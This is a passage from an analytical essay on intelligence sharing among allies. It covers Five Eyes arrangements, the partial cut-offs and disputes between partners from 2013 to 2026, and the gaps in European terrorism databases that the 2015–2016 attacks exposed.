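The partners share equipment too. In the 1950s they had their own telecommunications links and common ciphers, and could give, lend, rent or sell each other devices. GCHQ told the committee that joint work with the NSA and other partners had since produced many of the major breakthroughs against foreign ciphers. Defence Intelligence wants any new British satellites to add to the five countries' combined capabilities, not duplicate American satellites.

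### Following one intercept

The wartime rules of the U.S. War Department and its British partners are detailed enough for us to trace a message from interception to use. Suppose a British station intercepts a machine-enciphered German message about a supply ship in the Mediterranean. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the School's wartime headquarters, decrypt and translate it. An American liaison officer there, who can see every decode, selects this one for an American general whose forces could attack the ship.

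A special British unit passes the message to the general in a cipher that only authorised recipients can read. An American officer trained at Bletchley works with the unit, partly to deal with "differences in language" between the two allies.

Before the general can order an attack, a reconnaissance aircraft has to go out, so that the Germans will have another explanation for how the Allies found the ship. The orders may not name the ship or repeat the exact time and place given in the message. Once the general has acted on the message, it has to be burned.

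A message intercepted today would take a different and less visible route. Suppose an Australian station collects it and makes the raw traffic available to Australia's partners, and an NSA analyst uses it in a report. GCHQ then reissues the report to British officials, as the committee says it regularly does with Five Eyes partners' reports. If MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wanted to show the report to a French colleague, it would need permission from the agency that produced the report.

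### What the partners keep from each other

The partners share human intelligence less freely than signals intelligence. The committee notes that SIS has traditionally been the British agency most reluctant to share with other countries, although the SIS chief said it now shares as much as it can with the Five Eyes. One reason for caution is that an agent's report may help a reader identify the agent, who could then be killed. Intercepts usually put people in less danger, and many come from equipment that will keep collecting no matter who reads the results.

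SIS and the CIA still tell each other some of their most sensitive secrets, including methods. But SIS said it moved slowly before any joint operation, to make sure the target country had not penetrated its partner.

American officials can also keep a report from the other four members by marking it NOFORN. Unlike the 1945 draft's exceptions for signals intelligence, the marking doesn't require anyone to tell the partners that the report exists, so they may not know how much is withheld.

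Whether the members also refrain from spying on each other is disputed. *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, an Associated Press report, describes the 1946 agreement as partly a deal not to spy on each other, and the chief of SIS told the committee that "we do not spy on Five Eyes countries". But the 1945 draft contains no such promise. It excludes the partners' own communications from the "foreign" ones they agreed to exchange, and a partner could still collect the others' communications for its own use without breaking that clause.

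The members may have separately promised not to spy on each other. The committee's report has a heading on the prohibition of espionage, but the sentence describing the arrangement is blacked out. The report does mention long-standing agreements that bar members from asking each other to target one another's citizens, which is a narrower commitment than a ban on spying. Outsiders cannot check whether the members keep either commitment.

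### Dependence and privacy

Dependence on the United States is the most obvious drawback for the other members. Defence Intelligence estimated in 2019 that about half of its source material came from the United States. The director of GCHQ said that if the Americans withdrew, every area of its intelligence work would suffer and in some areas it could not operate at all. The committee thought a breakdown highly unlikely but urged ministers to keep enough British capability to manage alone.

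Keeping American goodwill also costs money. GCHQ told the committee that Britain needed "to be seen to pull our weight" to keep receiving the benefits. A British government wanting to cut intelligence spending would have to consider what it might lose from Washington as well as what it would lose at home.

A single leak can do more damage when partners share intelligence more deeply. The agencies told the committee that Snowden's disclosures led to a severe dip in intelligence output.

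The privacy concern is that one government could use a partner to get around its own laws. GCHQ says that no member may ask another to do something that would be unlawful for either of them. After the Snowden leaks, the committee investigated claims that GCHQ had obtained American intelligence on people in Britain without a warrant. It found no evidence of unlawful conduct, because a warrant was in place each time GCHQ had sought information from the United States.

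That answers the accusation about requests. But the partners built their system on passing material without a request, and the rule and the finding, as the committee words them, don't address cases where a partner sends something the recipient could not lawfully have collected or asked for. Other British safeguards may well cover this, but the published report doesn't show whether they do.

Watchdogs also have trouble seeing what the agencies do together. In October 2020 the heads of the British agencies asked the committee to narrow its inquiry significantly. The committee called this an unacceptable attempt to frustrate its work. The government later gave it a heavily redacted copy of a confidential annex on the agencies' operations, written by the judge-led office that inspects them. The committee met these obstacles despite its legal right to secret information, and it has no authority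 in the countries where most people affected by the sharing live.

### Why it has lasted

People usually attribute the partnership's durability to shared language and law, American dominance, mutual dependence or professional habit. All four are present at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
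|---|---|---|
| Common language and law | Very useful allies stay outside because they lack them | A country such as Japan becomes a full member and the sharing works as well as before |
| American dominance | Sharing among the other four shrinks when Washington withdraws from a subject | The other four go on sharing much as before |
| Mutual dependence | A member loses access when its contribution stops being useful | A member with little to offer keeps full access for decades |
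| Professional habit | Sharing weakens when joint teams break up, even though the intelligence is still useful | Sharing stops as soon as leaders quarrel, although the same staff are in place |

A shared language and legal tradition were not enough for a country to join. In the mid-1950s the Commonwealth also included India and Pakistan, which used English in government and had inherited much of their law from Britain, but the UKUSA text recognised only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborators. London had to ask for Washington's views before beginning arrangements with any other Commonwealth country. A common language and legal tradition may still be necessary, since no country without them has joined. GCHQ told the committee that the barriers to a new member in signals intelligence "remain formidable", but it attributed them to the trust required rather than to language or law.

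American power may give the other members good reason to stay in the partnership today, but it is a poor explanation of why the original terms were so even. Britain led the work on German ciphers in 1943, and the 1945 draft put the same obligations on both sides. The draft also gave Britain a veto over American dealings with Australia and New Zealand. Walsh sees some hierarchy in the post-war agreements, but Washington did not supervise its partners as it supervised Gehlen's organisation.

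The evidence for mutual dependence is stronger, though much of it comes from British officials, who have good reason to stress how useful they are. GCHQ told the committee that the Americans particularly value its mathematicians and its access to internet traffic. Its director said that the president's intelligence briefing includes GCHQ material almost every day, and that neither side could easily cut the other off.

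New Zealand is harder to explain, because GCHQ says the country does not contribute much to the common pool of signals intelligence. New Zealand does have some unique capabilities, but the published report does not say what they are or how much intelligence the country receives in return. If it receives nearly as much as Canada, dependence cannot fully explain the sharing.

GCHQ and SIS are the two British agencies that deal most with the Americans. GCHQ and the NSA share intelligence more freely than SIS and the CIA do. Language, law and American power cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for both pairs. A habit of cooperation might, since the signals agencies have exchanged staff and standardised their work since the 1940s. But agents are also more dangerous to share than intercepts, so the comparison does not prove that habit is the cause.

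GCHQ also says that a British–American disagreement over using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in telecommunications networks did not affect the scale or quality of its cooperation with the NSA. This could be because the two agencies cooperate out of habit, or because they badly need each other.

On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that dependence and habit reinforce each other. Once two agencies use common ciphers and procedures and have staff in each other's buildings, sharing one more report takes little effort, but rebuilding the work alone would take a lot. Monthly counts of the reports exchanged before and after a political quarrel would test this much better. The agencies keep figures of this kind, and MI5 gave the committee its total for the year to November 2020, but the published report replaces the number with asterisks.

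## Leaks, quarrels and cut-offs between allies

Intelligence agencies don't publish how much they share, so the best available evidence is how allies acted after a leak or a quarrel. Usually they limited sharing on one subject, or for a short time, and kept the rest of the relationship. New Zealand, for example, lost American intelligence for a time over its ban on ships carrying nuclear weapons, but it is still in the Five Eyes.

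Partial limits on intelligence sharing are easy to impose. The Just Security essay *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* describes sharing as a network of separate channels. Some are formal, like the Five Eyes, and others are as informal as two analysts writing to each other on a secure system. Reports also carry markings that show which foreign partners may see them. An official can leave a country off the list, exclude a topic or require a lawyer's approval without stopping other reports.

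### Leaks that did not end the sharing

Snowden's disclosures in 2013 caused trouble between governments as well as a dip in intelligence output. They revealed that the NSA had tapped German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone for years, as Larres recalls in *Western intelligence cooperation is in crisis* (2026). They also led to the discovery that Germany's own BND had helped the NSA monitor European officials.

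Germany temporarily halted some of the internet surveillance that the BND did at the NSA's request during parliamentary and legal reviews. According to Just Security, cooperation then resumed on stricter terms. German oversight bodies wanted clearer limits and more formal requests from the Americans, and both sides accepted tighter auditing of whom they could monitor and under what authority.

In 2017 President Trump disclosed highly sensitive Israeli counterterrorism intelligence to Russian officials in the Oval Office. Larres names the Russian ambassador, Sergei Kislyak, as one of them. The third-party rule exists to prevent such disclosures, and this one alarmed the Israelis. But the originator of intelligence can do little to enforce the rule except threaten to share less in future. Neither Larres nor Just Security reports that Israel suspended sharing, though outsiders would probably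 not know if it had held back some of its best reports.

In 2023, secret US Defense Department documents about the war in Ukraine appeared on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. The leak came from the American side, yet Larres says Washington has since become overly cautious with its allies and marks a large part of its intelligence NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals). The essay gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of this is new.

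A partner that expects decades of useful reports has good reason to overlook one breach, as the repeated game would predict. The three leaks were also easier to overlook because they looked like theft or carelessness, which are weaker evidence of what a government may do next than a deliberate decision to withhold intelligence.

### The Ukraine pause of March 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, during Ukraine's war with Russia. The CIA confirmed the decision, and sharing resumed on 11 March after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* (2025), an interview with the intelligence historian Calder Walton, describes the pause as a way to force Ukraine to negotiate with Russia. Walton thought it had worked, and added that governments had stopped sharing intelligence before, but usually with countries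 that were not close allies.

Ukraine had few ways to resist because it relied on American intelligence to detect incoming missiles and choose targets. European governments could not easily replace this intelligence, since some American weapons need American data to work. Walton agreed with other commentators that a long cut-off would have left Ukraine effectively blind.

Ukraine also has intelligence it could withhold in return. Its services know Russia well and, according to Walton, gave Washington important information about Russian interference in the 2016 American election. But withholding such information would have antagonised the government whose help Ukraine needed most, and valuable intelligence gives a state little bargaining power if it cannot survive its partner's retaliation.

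The pause also worried governments not involved in it. Ben Wallace, a former British defence secretary, said that had he been in office, he would have asked for a review of how far Britain depended on American arms and intelligence. In RUSI's *Intelligence sharing and NATO*, Melvin, an analyst at the British defence think tank, called the pause a "flashing amber light" for America's partners, but added that the relationship was "not yet in a crisis".

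### Limits on single subjects

On 20 July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, signed an order marking all information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN, which kept it from the other four members of the Five Eyes. Novaya Gazeta Europe, citing a CBS News report, says the order also limited sharing between American agencies. Unnamed officials who described the order said military and diplomatic intelligence unrelated to the talks was still shared.

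The White House gave no reason. A plausible one is that the allies had their own views on how the war should end, and knowing Washington's plans would have helped them object. This explanation fits Walsh's account of withholding.

Former American officials disagreed about how much the order mattered. Steven Cash, who had worked for the CIA, thought it could weaken the common intelligence picture that the Five Eyes provide. Ezra Cohen, a senior Pentagon intelligence official in Trump's first term, replied that the five had always kept a lot from one another where their interests diverged. Cohen is right that NOFORN is routine, but it is less often applied to a whole subject on which the allies are also making policy and where a settlement would affect them.

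Three months later the Netherlands limited what it sent to the United States. Erik Akerboom, who headed the Dutch civilian intelligence service, said in October 2025 that it now shared intelligence with the United States "case-by-case", as De Rita reports in *Dutch Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S*. Peter Reesink, the head of Dutch military intelligence, cited human rights violations and the politicisation of intelligence as reasons. American officials already treat most foreign partners this way, but for a close ally it means that someone now has to justify sharing a report that might once have been sent routinely.

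Britain set a narrower limit in late 2025, when it reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. The United States had begun attacking such boats instead of stopping them and arresting the crews, so British intelligence on a boat's position might have helped to kill the people on board. Just Security cites the international lawyers Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman, who thought that continuing to share such information could itself be unlawful.

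Larres writes that London refuses to pass on intelligence from the region, which suggests a broad ban. Just Security describes a limit on one kind of operation and notes that London has not suggested it stopped sharing maritime intelligence in general. The narrower account fits better with a decision about legal liability, because a report on a Russian submarine, for example, would not help anyone attack a drug boat.

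The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, reports that Colombian President Gustavo Petro went further and halted all intelligence sharing with the United States over American counter-drug policy. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) says only that Britain, Colombia and Canada may have stopped or adjusted sharing on the boats.

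These cuts had a different purpose from the pause in American sharing with Ukraine. Washington wanted Ukraine to change its policy and could resume sharing once it did. Britain wanted to avoid taking part in the strikes, so it has reason to keep its limit for as long as they continue. That may be why the American pause lasted days, while Larres still described the British limit as in force in July 2026.

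### Ukraine's missing missile warnings in October 2026

In October 2026 Ukraine said that American warnings of Russian ballistic missiles had stopped, and Washington denied it. The United States can detect a launch immediately and has in the past warned Ukraine, which can then alert the public and use its air defences. A Russian Iskander missile reaches its target within minutes, so a late warning is of little use.

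On 13 October Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that no partner had warned Ukraine about five missiles that hit Kyiv, according to PBS News' *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026). Five days later he told the American broadcaster NBC that the United States had blocked its warnings for three days and then restored them. He said European governments had kept sending intelligence but could not replace the American warnings. IANS's *US intelligence blackout hurt Ukraine* (2026) reports that Zelensky also blamed Washington for limits on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use, and said those limits were still in place.

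American officials denied all of this on the record. Trump said the United States had not stopped sharing intelligence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also denied any pause (Euronews, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nobody in the administration had ordered the Starlink limits and that he knew nothing about an interruption in intelligence sharing.

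CNN reported on 12 October that, according to two anonymous European officials, Washington had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites (relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). Trump blamed those strikes for record diesel prices in the United States, where elections were approaching. The Washington Post reported a similar threat on 14 October, after the missiles hit Kyiv, citing a single source. But an anonymous senior Ukrainian official told the Associated Press that the explanation Ukraine had received was a "failure", which suggested a problem such as bad weather.

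The timing makes a deliberate cut plausible, and a three-day gap is harder to blame on the weather than one missed warning. But the threat reported on 14 October was to cut off all intelligence immediately if the strikes continued, which implies that much of it was still flowing. Someone may have stopped only the missile warnings, or the warnings may have failed for technical reasons at a very bad moment. Ukraine itself may not know which, because withholding is so hard to detect, and after such threats it is likely to assume the gap was deliberate even if the cause was technical.

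The question came up again in December. Meduza's *US to halt intelligence sharing with Ukraine if government shuts down* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon had drafted an order to halt all support for Ukraine if Congress failed to extend government funding. Such a cut would not depend on Ukraine's behaviour, so Ukraine could do nothing to prevent it.

### Other disputes in 2026

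Israel threatened to reduce intelligence cooperation with Britain in September 2026, after Britain imposed sanctions over Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Tzipi Hotovely, who runs the Israeli government's public diplomacy, made the threat, according to Israel National News' *National Public Diplomacy Director* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary said the same day that he was confident sharing would continue, Harding reports in *UK confident Israel intelligence sharing to continue despite 'damaging' sanctions backlash* (2026). Both officials were speaking to audiences they needed to please, and their statements don't show what the intelligence services did.

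In early October, Ralph Goff, a former CIA station chief, still described a break in intelligence ties between Israel and Britain as a possibility. In Shapiro's *Former CIA chief warns Israel could cut intelligence ties with Britain* (2026), Goff suggests that a break would hurt SIS more than the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. If so, Israel risks less than Britain by threatening one.

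The United States and Canada quarrelled more openly, with less apparent effect on intelligence. In November 2026 anonymous officials said that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had issued a classified memo restricting defence relations with Canada. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) describes the memo as part of a wider clash that includes Trump's repeated threats to annex Canada. The Pentagon then publicly accused Canada of not being "a credible partner".

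Officials in both countries nevertheless said intelligence cooperation was unaffected, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Ottawa says it has seen no change in U.S. military ties* (2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said the restrictions mostly covered American military staff attending Canadian social events and think tank meetings, Cook reports in *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon Blasts Canada After ‘Secret Memo’* (2026). Officials would want to play down any damage, but Rounds's description is specific enough to be believable.

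### What the cases have in common

| Case | What stopped | Reason | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships | American intelligence to New Zealand | The ban | For a time | New Zealand's membership of the Five Eyes |
| Germany after the Snowden disclosures | Some German internet surveillance for the NSA | German help in monitoring European officials | Until reviews were complete | Other cooperation |
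| Disclosure of Israeli intelligence to Russia, 2017 | No reported suspension | – | – | Israeli–American sharing |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | American intelligence to Ukraine | Pressure to negotiate with Russia | Days | Unclear |
| NOFORN order, July 2025 | American intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine talks to the other Five Eyes members | None given | No known end | Unrelated military and diplomatic intelligence |
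| Netherlands, October 2025 | Some Dutch intelligence to the United States | Politicisation and human rights | No known end | Reports approved case by case |
| Britain, late 2025 | British intelligence on suspected drug boats | Legality of American strikes | At least until July 2026 | Other British–American sharing |
| Colombia, late 2025 | All Colombian intelligence to the United States, by one account | American counter-drug policy | Unclear | Disputed |
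| Israel and Britain, September 2026 | A threatened reduction, unconfirmed | British sanctions over settlements | – | All sharing, according to Britain's expectations |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | American missile warnings, according to Ukraine | Pressure or technical failure | Three days, according to Zelensky | European intelligence |
| Canada, November 2026 | Some defence contacts | Wider political dispute | Unclear | Intelligence cooperation, according to officials |

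Total cuts are rare in the table, and the two clearest candidates are doubtful. Colombia's halt may have been partial, and the March 2025 pause may have left some channels open. A state that imposes a total cut loses everything it was getting in return. It also punishes its partner by withholding intelligence on subjects unrelated to the quarrel.

Political leaders or the officials they appoint made most of the deliberate cuts. The Netherlands is an exception, where the heads of the intelligence services announced the change themselves. Just Security expects the strain to appear first among lawyers, political appointees and the people who set disclosure rules, while liaison officers and joint teams carry on. Those working contacts can help sharing recover quickly once leaders reconcile, because they don't have to be rebuilt. They give much less protection to a partner like Ukraine, whose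 missile warnings come from equipment that only the United States controls.

The cases also suggest that the more a state relies on a partner's intelligence, the less it can safely withhold from that partner. The United States could stop sharing with Ukraine without much immediate harm to itself. Britain, which relies far more on its partner, held back reports on one narrow subject. Walton cites a frequently repeated estimate that the United States supplies 75% to 80% of all Five Eyes intelligence. It is unclear how anyone would measure that, but even a much lower share would explain why Britain did not withhold more.

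A state that depends on American intelligence can still withhold some of its own. Britain and the Netherlands both held back intelligence that the United States would have to replace, and they went on receiving what they needed. This works only as long as Washington doesn't retaliate in kind, and a partner that had watched what happened to Ukraine would choose carefully what to withhold.

### Crisis or quiet rebalancing?

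Larres argues that Western intelligence cooperation is in deep crisis and that trust among the allies is at an all-time low. The evidence includes the leaks, Britain's limit on intelligence sharing in the Caribbean, the growing use of NOFORN and the Trump administration's contempt for its allies. In a 2025 report, Denmark's military intelligence service described the United States as a potential security risk, according to The Cipher Brief. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* reports that Australian experts have called for a classified audit of their country's dependence on Washington.

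Just Security interprets much the same evidence as a quiet rebalancing. On this view, the allies still want American intelligence but are protecting themselves against sudden changes in American policy. European services also added conditions to their cooperation after 2001, over secret detention and drone strikes, but kept cooperating each time. The chief of SIS, Blaise Metreweli, is looking for new partnerships to reduce Britain's reliance on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). Her search suggests that SIS is preparing for a less reliable partner and that a break has not already happened.

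Some of the new arrangements are weak evidence for either view. The European Commission is setting up a unit to combine intelligence that member states already hold, but it planned this long before the boat strikes. Sweden is creating a civilian foreign intelligence agency partly because of the war in Ukraine. Japan's new central intelligence body could make the country less dependent on the United States, or a more useful partner to it.

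A change in officials' default behaviour would be better evidence of a crisis. Just Security suggests watching whether allies go from sharing intelligence unless there is a reason not to, to withholding it unless they are sure sharing is safe. Services might withdraw a few liaison officers, narrow access to their databases or tell analysts to use American reports only to fill gaps. Outsiders would see almost none of this. The Dutch policy comes closest to a public example, but it involves only one country.

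For the Five Eyes, rebalancing fits the evidence better than a crisis does. The known limits on sharing are narrow, and nobody has shown that most signals intelligence sharing has stopped. The evidence for a crisis is mostly about political relations, which can be terrible while the agencies work normally. However, much of the evidence for rebalancing comes from officials who would say the same thing in a crisis.

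Ukraine's position is much worse. It lost American intelligence once, says it lost missile warnings again, and has faced repeated threats of a complete cut-off. The first Just Security assessment came before the dispute of October 2026, which makes the idea of a limited adjustment harder to apply to Ukraine. In October 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly visited Brussels to persuade European officials that American intelligence agencies were steadier than the White House. They may well be, but in March 2025 they carried out the administration's decision to stop sharing with Ukraine.

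## Pooling terrorism data in Europe after the 2015–2016 attacks

In 2015 and 2016, European governments were on good terms, wanted to stop the same people and had built common databases to do it, yet the officer who needed a fact often couldn't see it. In most of the disputes between allies since 2025, by contrast, a government decided to withhold intelligence. The Islamic State group killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015 and 32 in Brussels on 22 March 2016. Police already knew some, if not most, of the attackers, according to a European Union report quoted in Daily Sabah's *EU warns of gaps in sharing intelligence on DAESH* (2016).

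### Three systems for three kinds of official

The Schengen Information System (SIS) serves police and border guards. It partly makes up for the lack of routine checks at borders within the Schengen area, to which most EU countries belong. When an officer looks up a name, the system returns either nothing or a "hit" with an instruction, such as to arrest the person or to note discreetly where they are going. After a hit, the officer calls a national office, the SIRENE bureau, which contacts the country that issued the alert. The best account of the system at the time is the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2016), from a French parliamentary inquiry into the Paris attacks.

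Europol, the EU's police agency, keeps fuller records. National police forces can use the Europol Information System to check whether another country has information on a suspect, a car or a phone number. A more restricted database, Focal Point Travellers, holds sensitive material on people who travel abroad to fight, and Europol's analysts search it for connections.

Domestic intelligence services have their own body, the Counter Terrorism Group (CTG). The Club of Berne, an informal association of European security services, set it up in 2001. The Club works outside the EU's institutions and does not expect members to share everything relevant, according to *Intelligence Cooperation in the European Union* (2017). In 2016 the CTG opened a platform in The Hague where officers meet regularly. It also has a database of foreign fighters that members can consult at any hour, according to Security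 Management's *Veiligheidsdiensten Europa werken intensiever samen*.

| | SIS | Europol | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in 2016 | Police and border guards in 29 countries | Mostly police, with some intelligence services and outside partners such as the FBI | Domestic intelligence services of the 28 EU states, Norway and Switzerland |
| Content | Short alerts with an instruction | Case records and analysis | Intelligence on suspects, mostly secret |
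| Legal basis | EU law | EU law | Voluntary cooperation outside the EU |

The systems had few links between them. Europol staff had to search the SIS by hand and could not copy what they found into Europol's own databases. They ran only 741 searches in 2015.

### Where the information stopped

At 9:10 on the morning after the Paris attacks, gendarmes near Cambrai in northern France stopped a car heading for Belgium. One of the three men in it was Salah Abdeslam, who had rented a car that the attackers used. Belgium had entered an alert on him in the Schengen Information System (SIS) that February, so the gendarmes got a hit. The instruction was to collect information discreetly and call the SIRENE bureau, with no reason given.

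The gendarmes called, gathered the details the bureau wanted about the car and the journey, and phoned them in at 9:40. They then let the car go. Four minutes later the French bureau sent its Belgian counterpart a form asking the reason for the alert. The Belgians rang back at about 10:45 and said that Abdeslam was a radicalised man who had wanted to fight in Syria.

The information was therefore held up at the Belgian bureau and came about an hour too late for the gendarmes at the roadside. The Assemblée nationale partly blamed Belgium for using the alert category for criminal matters instead of the one for state security. But a French police official told the inquiry that both categories can cover terrorism and that they differ in which authority issues the alert. The inquiry's proposal to add an explicit terrorism warning to alerts would have helped the gendarmes more than a change of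 category.

The French had also not yet linked Abdeslam to the car that their own police had found outside the Bataclan concert hall during the night. Prosecutors did not learn until 13:50 that he had rented it.

Belgium, Turkey and the Netherlands each had some of the information about Ibrahim El Bakraoui, one of the Brussels airport bombers. El Bakraoui had skipped parole in Belgium after serving less than half of a ten-year sentence for armed robbery. Turkey caught him near the Syrian border on 11 June 2015 and put him on a plane to Amsterdam on 14 July, according to the Belgian interior minister's account in The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

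Turkey notified the Dutch that same morning through a Turkish-language electronic drop box that officials normally checked twice a day. The urgent message had the subject line "Itinerary" and gave no reason for the expulsion, the Dutch justice ministry said, according to The Times of Israel's *Foreign fighters are evading Europe's security net*. A Belgian police liaison officer in Turkey received a separate message and asked for details. Belgian authorities thought El Bakraoui was a criminal but not a militant. He had no record in the Netherlands, as VRT NWS's *Did Zaventem terrorist pay a bung?* notes, and Belgium had not asked Dutch police to hold him, so nobody detained him.

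Euronews (2016) reported that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, accused Belgium of failing to act, while the Dutch said Turkey had not followed normal procedures. Both complaints may be fair. Turkey suspected Ibrahim El Bakraoui of trying to join the fighting in Syria, Belgium knew he had broken his parole, and the Dutch controlled the airport where he landed. Turkey's notice did not reach anyone who both understood it and could meet the plane.

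France had a better arrangement with Turkey. Under an informal protocol that followed a ministerial visit in November 2014, Turkey would detain a French suspect, let France assess the danger and hold the person briefly until French judicial authorities could take over. By mid-2016 Turkey had sent back 137 French jihadists this way. That figure doesn't show how many others evaded detention, but an agreed routine seems to have worked better than an urgent message that gave no reason.

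Anis Amri, who drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, had used many identities in Germany. A search on one name won't find a file that another office keeps under a different name, so the main difficulty was matching the records to him. The Schengen Information System (SIS) had the same weakness that year, because officers could use its 90,000 fingerprints only to confirm a doubtful identity, not to search for an unknown one. False names were only part of the problem, since German police already considered Amri dangerous.

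### Who supplied the names

Five of the EU's 28 members reported more than 90% of the verified foreign fighters that member states entered in Focal Point Travellers in 2015. Daily Sabah reported that member states had given Europol 2,956 names by April 2016, while official estimates put the number of EU citizens who had gone to fight at about 5,000.

Some of this unevenness reflects where the fighters came from. The Assemblée nationale counted more than 3,800 from the ten worst-affected European countries, roughly three-quarters of the total if the estimate of 5,000 is about right. But only five countries supplied over 90% of the names, a higher concentration than the fighters' origins alone seem to explain.

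States also counted foreign fighters differently. Bures (2018), in *EU's Response to Foreign Fighters*, lists the lack of a common EU definition among the obstacles to a joint response. Officials were unsure whether to report only people then in Syria and Iraq, or also those on their way, those who had returned and those reported dead, according to the Council of the EU's *Information sharing in the counter-terrorism context* (2016). In this note, the EU's counterterrorism coordinator asked governments why they shared so little. The figures in this table come from the same note.

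| | May 2015 | May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fighters in Focal Point Travellers | 1,789 | 5,769 |
| Of these, supplied by EU states | 1,522 | 3,303 |
| Fighters and supporters in the Europol Information System | 1,163 | 4,129 |
| Of these, supplied by EU states | – | 1,700 |

The totals more than tripled in a year, but countries and organisations outside the EU supplied over half of the growth in Focal Point Travellers. By December 2016 the Europol Information System held records from 24 countries on more than 7,800 fighters, according to Europol. That is more than the estimated number of European fighters, so the database must include many people from elsewhere, and its size is weak evidence of how complete the European part was.

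### Why states held back

Some obstacles were legal. Europol had no connection to the EU's visa database or to Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Frontex, the EU border agency, had no access to the SIS. In one member state, a special prosecutor had to approve anything sent to Europol or the SIS, which caused delays and sometimes refusals.

Incompatible systems added to the work. Several countries could not upload records automatically, and some had to enter the same person in two or three Europol databases because Europol was not legally allowed to do it for them. Services also classified much of their terrorism intelligence as secret or above, but Europol's messaging system would not be able to carry even "confidential" material, one level lower, until the autumn of 2016.

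The division between police and intelligence services probably did more damage. A security service could send a report to its counterpart abroad through the CTG, but the counterpart might not show it to its own police. The Belgian House of Representatives' *Investigation committee Terrorist Attacks 22 March 2016* (2018) describes Belgium as one of the best at sharing through Europol and Interpol, the worldwide police organisation, but it found unconnected databases, an "island mentality" in places, and no culture of sharing within and between the Belgian services. The services had a lot of concrete information before the Brussels attacks and did not make enough use of it.

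More sharing would not have solved all of these problems. Some Belgian services were already overwhelmed by unfiltered information, and the federal judicial police in Brussels kept a list of cases it had no staff to investigate.

Fear of leaks grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of exposing a source, the risk is 1% with one recipient but about 24% with 27 (1 − 0.99²⁷). Some states told the Council of the EU that the operational risk of using Europol outweighed the benefit. One of them avoided searching the Europol Information System in terrorism cases because officials elsewhere would learn that it was interested in a particular name. Governments reported no data breaches at Europol, though they could not have reported leaks they hadn't noticed.

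But the number of members cannot be the main explanation, because several of the governments that held back from Europol praised the CTG, which had 30 member countries. Its members were all intelligence services and could exchange secret material. This fits Tuinier's finding that intelligence officers trust people they regard as genuine colleagues. Europol was outside that circle, and even many police officers preferred older networks that had grown out of personal contacts, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Understanding Europol in three dilemmas*.

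States in a large pool also have an incentive to free-ride, using what others supply while contributing little. Suppose sharing a report imposes a burden of 3 on the sender, in work and risk, and gives each of the 28 EU states, including the sender, a benefit of 1. The total benefit is 28, but the sender's own benefit is less than its burden, so it keeps the report to itself. When only two states share intelligence, one can punish the other's free-riding by sending less, but in a pool this also punishes the other 26 members.

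The lopsided figures are weaker evidence of free-riding in Europe than they appear. A free-rider would search the databases often and add little to them, but several governments said they seldom searched the Europol Information System for terrorism cases because they doubted it was useful. This looks more like a vicious circle, in which a database with few names attracts few users, who then see no reason to add names.

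### Why the shared bodies exist at all

Given these obstacles, it is surprising that states built any of these bodies. *Sharing Secrets* (Fägersten, 2010) seeks to explain why they did, since earlier researchers had expected multilateral intelligence cooperation to bring low gains and high risks. The study covers Europol, the CTG and the EU Situation Centre (the forerunner of today's Intelligence Analysis Centre), and draws partly on interviews with intelligence officers from eleven countries.

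It concludes that governments' wishes only partly explain how cooperation develops. The self-interest and culture of the national agencies also matter, and so do officials in international bodies who promote new arrangements. Cooperation also depends on how far a body's design reflects the unequal power of its members. Theories of sharing between two states usually treat each state as a single actor, so they tend to miss the influence of the agencies' self-interest and culture.

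The point about agencies fits what happened five years later. The EU had adopted rules in 2005 on sending terrorism case information to Europol and to Eurojust, its agency for cooperation between prosecutors, but by 2016 only a few members applied them in full. Many security services went on using the CTG, which they ran themselves. Governments could still override their agencies' habits. According to the Council of the EU note, contributions improved noticeably where interior ministers got personally involved.

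### What the reforms changed

After the Paris attacks, France and Belgium gave Europol far more material than it had received from any earlier investigation. By May 2016 a Europol task force had received over 16.7 terabytes, including phone records and computer files. Europol opened a European Counter Terrorism Centre in January 2016 to make this kind of work permanent, although Europol's 2016 budget included no new posts for the centre. The number of member states connected to the counterterrorism section of Europol's messaging system rose from 15 in December 2015 to all 28 by May 2016.

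Europol also let states limit the exposure of names they shared by entering them as "hidden hits". If another country searched for such a name, it would learn only of a possible match, and the state that had entered the name would learn of the search. In 2019 the EU adopted laws to link its border, visa, asylum and police databases, partly so that officials could identify people recorded under several names.

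The pooled data produced some leads. In February 2016 Europol checked the contacts of a suspected Islamic State member arrested in France and found that one was under arrest in another country in a migrant-smuggling case. Checks on Greek islands that spring produced 70 matches with Europol's databases, four of which suggested links to terrorism.

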